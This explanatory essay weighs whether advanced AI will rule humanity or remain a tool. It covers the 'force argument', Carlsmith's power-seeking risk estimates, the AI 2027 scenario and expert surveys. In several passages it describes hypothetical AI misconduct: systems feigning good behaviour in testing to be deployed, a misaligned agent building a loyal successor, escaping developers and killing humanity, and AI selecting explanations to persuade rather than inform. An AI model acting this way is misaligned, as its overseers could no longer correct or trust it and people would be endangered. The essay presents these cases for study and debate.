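# Will AI Rule or Remain a Tool? The Argument That Those Who Command Force Will Keep Command of AI

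## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The force argument is a reason to doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will rule or destroy humanity in the near future. Its premise is that human organisations now command armies, police forces, power stations and chip factories, want to keep that command, and would act against anything that threatened it, including machines. On this view, advanced AI will remain a tool for some time, however capable it becomes, and the danger comes from whoever controls it.

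Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing, all raised the worry behind this debate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Experts still disagree about it, sometimes sharply. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that Bengio and Hinton take seriously the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

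Set out in steps, the force argument runs as follows:

1. To rule or destroy people, an agent must command enough force to overcome their resistance.
2. Human organisations command that force now, and AI systems rely on people for power, chips and repair.
3. Those organisations want to keep power and will act against any rival, including an AI.
4. They will be able to see such a rival coming and stop it.

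The conclusion is that in the near term AI serves whichever people command it.

Different writers have made different parts of this argument. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that nobody can control the world without manpower and infrastructure. The analyst Ben Thompson wrote in *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery, March 2026) that the US government would not tolerate an independent power structure built on AI, though the rival he had in mind was a company, not its software.

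"Near term" means roughly the next ten years, until about 2036. The figure is a convention, but the argument needs some limit because premise 2 describes present conditions, which will change. Lee acknowledged that robots might do a large share of physical work within a few decades, and that an AI takeover might then become more plausible.

The conclusion also goes a little beyond what the premises support. If all four premises are true, no AI will rule or destroy humanity soon. But an AI system could still escape its owners' control, do a good deal of damage and serve nobody, without coming close to ruling.

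### Command of force

The best-known account of what it means to command force comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state by its means rather than its ends, as a group of people who successfully claim "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in their own territory. Under this definition, anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits.

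Such a monopoly requires people as well as weapons. According to Weber, lasting rule requires control of a staff that obeys and of the material goods needed for violence. The staff obey partly because they think tradition, personal charisma or law makes the ruler legitimate, and partly because they want pay and social honour and fear losing them. Weber thought it characteristic of the modern state that its staff do not own their equipment. A salaried officer, for example, uses a tank that belongs to the state. The phrase *means of violence* covers both people and equipment: the soldiers, police, weapons and command systems by which some people can compel others.

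On this account, an AI with the goal of ruling would need the same thing as a human usurper: soldiers and police who obeyed it, or machines good enough to replace them. Premise 1 perhaps groups destruction with rule too quickly. Killing people, unlike ruling them, does not require their continued obedience unless the killer depends on them to keep the electricity on.

A *principal* is the person or organisation for whom an AI system, soldier or employee acts. For example, a bank that sets an AI system to check loan applications is the system's principal. A *tool* is something whose effects a principal directs and can correct or stop. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. A system can be both under these definitions, but people dispute whether a system that acts on its own can remain a tool in practice. Researchers use the term *misalignment* when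 an AI system pursues something other than what its principals intend.

### Takeover, disempowerment and loss of control

Bales uses *AI takeover* to mean that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. The outcome that matters is that humanity can no longer decide its own future. *Human disempowerment* is a broader term, meaning that people lose the ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not anyone seized power. Bales divides it into three forms. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

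These terms rest on a distinction between power over others and power to achieve things. Person A has power over person B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power to achieve things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Bales gives an example that separates the two. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do much more than before, and the patients can also do more because they are well. The researcher has gained power to achieve things without anyone losing any.

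The difference matters because the two sides of the debate often have different kinds of power in mind. Many AI safety researchers rely on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all seek power and survival because both are useful for most goals. As Bales points out, this thesis is fundamentally about power to achieve things. The force argument is about power over people. An AI system could accumulate money, computing capacity and technical knowledge, as instrumental convergence predicts, without commanding anyone. Inferring directly from "AI will gain power" that "people will lose it" therefore confuses the two kinds of power.

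The worry remains because one kind of power can be turned into the other, as when money is used to hire people or technology to make weapons. An AI system could also harm people without commanding them, by taking so much of the land, energy and raw materials that they could not live well, or perhaps at all. Premise 1 holds in that case only if the system would have to overcome resistance to take those resources.

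Bales describes another case that bears on the force argument, although he does not offer it for that purpose. In it, humanity keeps weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that AI systems prefer to leave the Earth alone and settle the rest of the galaxy. People keep their armies and live well, but they have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. The case is no use as a forecast for the next ten years, but it separates keeping the means of violence from keeping a say over the future, which the force argument tends to treat as the same thing.

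Bales concludes that radical disempowerment requires very strong assumptions about AI, and he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. That expectation is similar to premises 3 and 4.

*Loss of control* is harder to pin down, since writers use it for different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the definitions in circulation and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open that people might regain control, for instance. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* the term covers only cases where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues propose three grades:

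- "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and which people can contain only with difficulty;
- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

Another disagreement is about whether loss of control includes people passively ceding it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this as well as AI systems actively undermining control. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active cases.

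From here on, "loss of control" means a situation in which no person or institution can correct or stop an AI system's harmful conduct. This is a much weaker condition than takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, if an AI system wrecked a country's payment networks and nobody could shut it down, that would be loss of control even if the system ruled nothing. The force argument might therefore be right about takeover without ruling out loss of control.

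### Four outcomes

Talk of AI "taking over" runs together several futures that would come about in different ways.

| Outcome | Who directs events afterwards | Does the force argument count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule by an AI | One or more AI systems that people cannot remove | Yes |
| Destruction by an AI | No human being: people die out, or civilisation collapses beyond repair | Yes |
| Rule by people using AI | A small group whose AI systems obey it | No |
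| Slow loss of human influence | Nobody in particular, as institutions come to need people less | No |

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about extinction. People are widely dispersed and live in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Likewise, a sceptic who shows that an AI could not kill everyone has not shown that it could not rule, or the reverse.

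If anything, the force argument makes rule by people using AI seem more likely. If AI systems obey whoever commands them and can do the work of the soldiers, police and officials on whom rulers have always depended, a few people might seize power without the human supporters they would once have needed. Writers on the subject call this an *AI-enabled coup*. Such rulers would not need the loyal staff Weber described, who are motivated by wages and a sense of honour.

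The argument also does not cover a slow loss of human influence, or *gradual disempowerment*, but for a different reason. Premises 3 and 4 concern a rival that organisations recognise and fight, and here there may be no rival. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an economy in which human labour's share of income falls toward zero. Output grows, and people may still live comfortably on investments or state payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions and people control less and less of the economy. Nobody revolts in this scenario, and the army may stay under human command throughout.

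The outcomes are not always easy to tell apart. A dictator who relies on AI systems for all his information, and could not replace them, still rules in name. Whether he rules in fact depends on whether he could correct or stop them. The same test determines whether an AI system is still a tool.

### Which AI the argument is about

Popular writing often calls the feared system "godlike AI". The phrase spread through *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published in the Financial Times in April 2023. Hogarth (2023) felt that the usual abbreviation, AGI (artificial general intelligence), did not convey how much was at stake. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. He added that no such system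 existed yet. The economist Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, still used "superintelligent godlike AI" for what safety researchers fear, and said that he was not very afraid of it.

Hogarth's definition of godlike AI includes the ability to transform the world, so asking whether such an AI could overpower its makers partly assumes the answer. *Superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, is the safer word because it leaves open how much such a system could do against people with guns. Hogarth used premise 3 in the same essay. He thought the Chinese Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build an AI that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping.

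The AI agents of December 2026 fall short of superintelligence, though they are changing fast. They write and run software and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described agents as failing reliably on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long human testers take to do it, and updated its results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

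AI models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

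## The case for loss of control, premise by premise

People who fear an AI takeover know that governments have armies, but they argue that capable AI systems could come to work against their makers and that people might fail to stop them in time. Perhaps the most careful version of this argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much AI safety research. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so that critics could say which one they doubted.

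He considered the period up to 2070, much longer than the ten years that the force argument covers. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would be one, and he thought permanent, unintended disempowerment very probably would be too.

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand reasonably well how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right that power is useful for most goals, such systems would have a reason to seek it even if nobody wanted them to.

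The feared accident differs from others, such as contamination from a nuclear plant, because an AI system with the wrong objectives might work against the people cleaning up after it. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith compares building such systems to building "a second advanced species", but he doesn't rest the case on that kind of comparison. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

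### Six premises and a multiplication

Each probability below is conditional on the premises above it, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last column gives the running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
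| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had come to think more likely.

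Premise 3 is about how hard alignment is compared with the temptation to skip it. With current methods, developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems pursue. A misaligned system might also behave well in testing in order to be deployed. But Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and that fear of lawsuits, regulation and personal harm would put developers off systems they were unsure about. Weighing both sides, he gave the premise a 40% probability, although he expected perfect alignment to be very difficult.

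The force argument applies mainly to premise 5. Carlsmith accepts much of it. He assumes that people will by default refuse to let AI systems keep power they have gained in unintended ways, which is close to premise 3 of the force argument. He also finds it plausible that people will contain a series of worsening failures in which AI systems steal money or seize control of infrastructure. Each failure might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. He notes that people have held back from nuclear power and human cloning more than a simple look at incentives would have predicted.

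He thinks premise 4, that people will see a rival coming and stop it, is stated too confidently. He gives three main reasons why correction might fail. AI capabilities might grow so quickly that people have little time to learn from early failures. Safe systems might cost more or do less than risky ones, putting careful developers and anyone using safe AI against unsafe AI at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment, until what it could gain by misbehaving outweighed the risk of detection. He puts premise 5 at 40%, which still gives people slightly better than even odds of avoiding total disempowerment after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage.

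Someone convinced by the force argument could accept all his other numbers and change only this one. If armies and police lower the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 4%, the overall probability falls to about 0.5%. But the probability that the first four premises all hold stays at 14%. That leaves a substantial chance of misconduct by AI systems that causes about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, even if none of them ever comes close to ruling.

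The first two premises also look more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, though it is less clear that these agents beat the best humans at work that brings real power. If we treat both premises as certain, the probabilities of the other four multiply to just under 10%.

### How much weight the total can bear

Carlsmith himself didn't have much confidence in his estimate. When he put low and high estimates into each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had two more general reasons for doubt. Detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered, and most of the people he talked to about the subject were friends and colleagues who already worried about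 it.

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also make the total too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the total. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. His figure is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

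Some readers thought that structuring the argument this way made the risk look too small. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that the report asks how catastrophe might come about, when it could ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compared this to a complaint by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to see many separate routes to disaster than one route with many steps. The choice makes a large difference. If safety requires six things to go right, each with an independent 90% chance, all six go right only 53% of the time. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the original report, noted that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed to the commenter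 like a lot of confidence.

Neither arrangement is obviously the correct one. The multiplication is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for its total.

### Three later versions

Soares later made the case much more confidently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute where both work. The book argues that its title is literally true of superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot choose what a system ends up wanting. The book compares this with evolution, which selected people for getting enough energy from food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence would probably want something equally remote from its training, and would have little use for humans. Developers could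 practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and they would get no second attempt if they failed with a stronger one.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reject premise 4 of the force argument. They do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky usually compares the situation to chess, where a weak player facing a much stronger one can't say which moves will beat him but can be fairly sure he will lose. The book does tell one illustrative story, in which an AI escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. The story also challenges premise 2, because the stricken world then hands over more computers and robots to replace the people it has lost. On premise 3 they are closer to the force argument, because their remedy is an international ban that states enforce, with military strikes if necessary, and it depends on governments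 wanting to stop a rival while they still can.

The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because both players start with the same pieces. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about how far intelligence can make up for starting with no pieces.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, spells out what the book leaves open. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an "AI 2027 worldview" in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities, and so to a range of risks. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, events go like this:

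1. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research.
2. China steals one of its models early in 2027, and both governments come to see AI as an arms race.
3. AI systems take over most of the research. Each generation helps to build the next, and the human staff struggle to follow the work.
4. In the autumn, researchers find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A memo about it leaks to the press.
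5. A committee of company leaders and officials considers a pause. It believes that China is only months behind, and votes to carry on.
6. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor is so useful that company leaders and officials increasingly follow its advice.
7. From 2028 the American and Chinese governments let their AI systems direct the building of robot factories and new weapons, each because the other is doing so.

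At about this point people can no longer refuse. The systems run the factories, design the weapons, and advise everyone who might order them to stop. In the story, the systems kill humanity with biological weapons in 2030, but by then nobody can resist.

People in this sequence do see the AI rival coming, but they carry on because they don't want to lose power to a human rival. This goes against the second half of premise 3, that organisations which want to keep power will act against an AI that threatens it. Premise 2 then stops being true because governments themselves pay for the robots that replace human workers. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, researchers build a safer system, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power, which is much closer to what the force argument would predict.

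A scenario this detailed is very unlikely to come true as written, and its authors have since revised their dates. It is valuable because it shows that each step could seem reasonable to the people taking it. The weakest step is perhaps the vote, which has to go the wrong way after the evidence is public.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) groups the book and the scenario as fast "rogue AI" routes to disaster, as opposed to gradual disempowerment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat AI takeover as one challenge among many, alongside new weapons and the risk of a *human* takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. They argue against the idea that humanity will either fail at alignment and lose power for good, or succeed and use aligned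 AI to solve all its other problems.

Their main concern is speed. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the two totals are comparable, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but human deliberation would not speed up to match. They imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

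MacAskill and Moorhouse need to reject less of the force argument than the others do. Even if governments command real armies and want to keep power, premise 4 may still fail because their procedures take months and the danger can develop in weeks. Their list already includes the force argument's conclusion that the danger lies in who controls the tool.

### How many experts believe it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some of the most recent expert estimates. The institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers of the median expert depended heavily on how fast AI improves before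 2030:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates don't measure the risk of AI takeover, since a takeover that killed few people would not count and a terrorist attack using AI might. But they fit the dispute over force fairly well. The rapid scenario includes physical work, which removes much of the dependence on human labour in premise 2, and the estimated risk by 2100 rises fivefold. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a very large one, which is a disagreement about premise 4. The median expert did expect a smaller disaster, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100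 billion of damage.

It therefore matters how soon the panel expects very capable AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. The definition required AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Another forecast suggests that the panel may underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

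The most quoted survey is from 2023, which is old for this field. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to estimate the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, restates the results for the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on a related question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

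The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to take the survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already believed in existential risk. About 20,000 researchers were invited and 2,778 took part, so the sample could be heavily self-selected. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses part of this criticism. Different respondents saw four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth.

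The form of the answer can matter far more than that. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". People who give such different answers probably have no settled probability in mind.

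Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the average answer beforehand was 50.5%. Individual experts with inside knowledge also give high figures, though not always for the same outcome. In 2023, Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Of these three figures, only Hubinger's covers roughly the same period as the force argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the panel's.

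An open-ended question gives a different impression. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. One respondent was worried about what people would do with much stupider AI, rather than about a rogue superintelligence.

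This is compatible with the 2023 survey, since someone can believe in a 5% risk of extinction and still worry more about fraud next year. It does suggest that most researchers think of AI as a tool that people may misuse. But few seem to fear a dictator armed with it, since only 3.9% mentioned the concentration of power.

AI models' estimates don't help here. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with loss of control by far the most common cause. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had written.

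### Why they disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks arguing with 11 experts worried about AI. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried expert put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Participants put in dozens of hours and could summarise each other's arguments well, so neither laziness nor misunderstanding seems to explain the remaining gap.

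Despite these differences, both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the worried group at 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group expected this in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

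So these sceptics held something close to the force argument, including its limit to the near term. Some argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The institute found that the groups also disagreed about how common dangerous goals would be in AI systems, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would change their minds.

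Neither superforecasters nor experts have the better track record yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups' 2022 tournament forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate.

*Why They Disagree*, a study first released in December 2025, looked at the same disagreement without bringing anyone together. In the revised version, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to pick out the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and two people checked a sample covering thirty speakers. They sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Of 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic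 ones from other speakers and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The differences came mainly from forecasts and causal beliefs, and seldom from values or current facts.

One of the comparisons is useful, even though podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts and the models had to supply unstated premises for about three quarters of the conclusions. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that permanent control of a superintelligence would require fault-free software for a century or more, and that nobody would get a second chance. Both regarded human extinction as unacceptable, but they differed over how quickly AI would become capable and whether people could recover from their mistakes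 with it.

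## Whether an AI that acts on its own is still a tool

Companies now sell AI agents that work for long stretches with little supervision, so the claim that AI will remain a tool may seem out of date already. Whether it is depends on what "tool" means. Writers on AI use the word in three ways:

- A *goalless* tool has no aims or values of its own, like a hammer.
- An *answer-only* tool gives people information and leaves them to act on it, like a map.
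- A *directed* tool, the sense used so far, may act by itself and may even have something like goals, as long as its principal can correct or stop it.

The force argument requires only that AI be a tool someone directs. Soldiers and officials have their own aims and often work unobserved, but a ruler can take away the pay and honour that Weber described. If an AI depended on a ruler in the same way, the ruler would still hold power.

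An AI that is a tool in one of the other senses may still be beyond human control. A computer worm has no wishes, but its author may be unable to call it back. A ruler may also be unable to correct a system that only answers questions, if he depends on it for all his information and could not replace it.

An essay from the Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, argues that AI has no goals of its own because only living things have purposes, so people must always tell a machine what to value. Even when a drone kills without a human making the final decision, the essay argues, people remain in control and responsible because they built it and chose the kind of target it looks for. This treats responsibility and control as the same thing. The essay cites a UN report on drones in Libya in 2020 that could attack without a data link to their operator. The operator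 is responsible for such an attack but can't call it off without a link.

### Tool AI and its critics

The best-known proposal to build only AI systems that answer questions is in Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the institute, which Yudkowsky had founded. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI benevolent goals. Karnofsky thought that if it ever switched on such an AI, the chance of disaster would be over 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the reasoning. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would allow no trial run.

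Karnofsky took Google Maps as his model of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. The remaining program contains no instruction to maximise the quantity, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He thought this should be the default picture of how advanced AI would work.

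Yudkowsky replied that displaying the answer is harder than it sounds. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. If the designers then required plans that people can understand, the program would be selecting its outputs partly by their effect on the reader, and the explanation with the best effect might not be true. Yudkowsky also denied that most software merely gives advice. A car adjusts its own fuel mix and a trading program places its own orders, because asking a human each time wouldn't be worth the effort.

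The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a human reviewer limits the speed of the whole process, and that this limit matters more as the AI improves. If an AI drafts a decision in ten minutes and a person takes another ten to check it, dropping the check doubles the speed. Once a better AI can draft the decision in one minute, dropping the check makes the process eleven times faster.

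The reviewer may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, were increasingly deciding the games.

Branwen expected agents to be more intelligent as well. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside software to consult should learn more from the same resources. An agent can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can match any tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when action doesn't help. Even Google Maps isn't entirely passive, since drivers who follow its directions change the traffic. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, adds that when someone asks an answer-only system for the best plan, the best plan may be to let the system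 itself act, because it is a very powerful resource the person already has.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of a single agent. He expected a large collection of services instead, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. A translation system might know more history and psychology than any human but use that knowledge only to translate the next sentence. Drexler accepted that people would also want agents, but he expected these to be products with definite tasks. If services could already do everything, a general agent with open-ended goals would add little.

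Drexler expected people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as when to launch a defensive missile, because speed is critical. In strategy, quality matters more than speed and the stakes are higher. An AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer a leader several excellent options, and the leader could choose quickly if necessary. Giving up the choice would add risk for little benefit, so he expected senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

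This is a good reason to expect leaders to keep the final word, but the final word may give a leader little control if AI systems write all the options and the leader has no other source of advice. Drexler answered that developers can train a system to give good advice without training it to get that advice accepted. He conceded that competition might still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

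### What the spread of agents did to these predictions

Branwen's economic prediction has held up best. Companies are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on their book's website.

Karnofsky was wrong to expect that advanced AI would mostly run as a tool, though he was partly right that carrying out an action is a separate step from choosing it. The same language model can answer a question in a chat window or, connected to a program that carries out its commands, work for hours as an agent. Developers could leave that program out, but they have decided not to. When people told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would build agents anyway, he answered that the remedy would be security measures to stop them, not a theory of benevolent goals.

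He pictured an explicit calculation with nothing like a wish in it. He did not foresee that developers would train language models on text by people who have wishes, and that the models could imitate those people. Branwen had thought the idea that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical. He changed his mind when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, proved good at imitating an agent, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. A system that only answers questions therefore can't be relied on to have no goals.

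GPT-3 also counts somewhat against Branwen's claim that intelligence depends on action. Current models still get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, and are trained to act afterwards.

Drexler's account was partly right. It suggested many specialised systems, whereas a single model now translates, writes software and helps with research. But companies do sell that model as a service, and a customer normally gives an agent a task and a spending limit. Most agents in use are therefore directed tools, at least formally, although they do more than answer questions.

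### Harari's knife

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). The owner of an ordinary knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, but Harari described AI as a knife that can make that decision itself.

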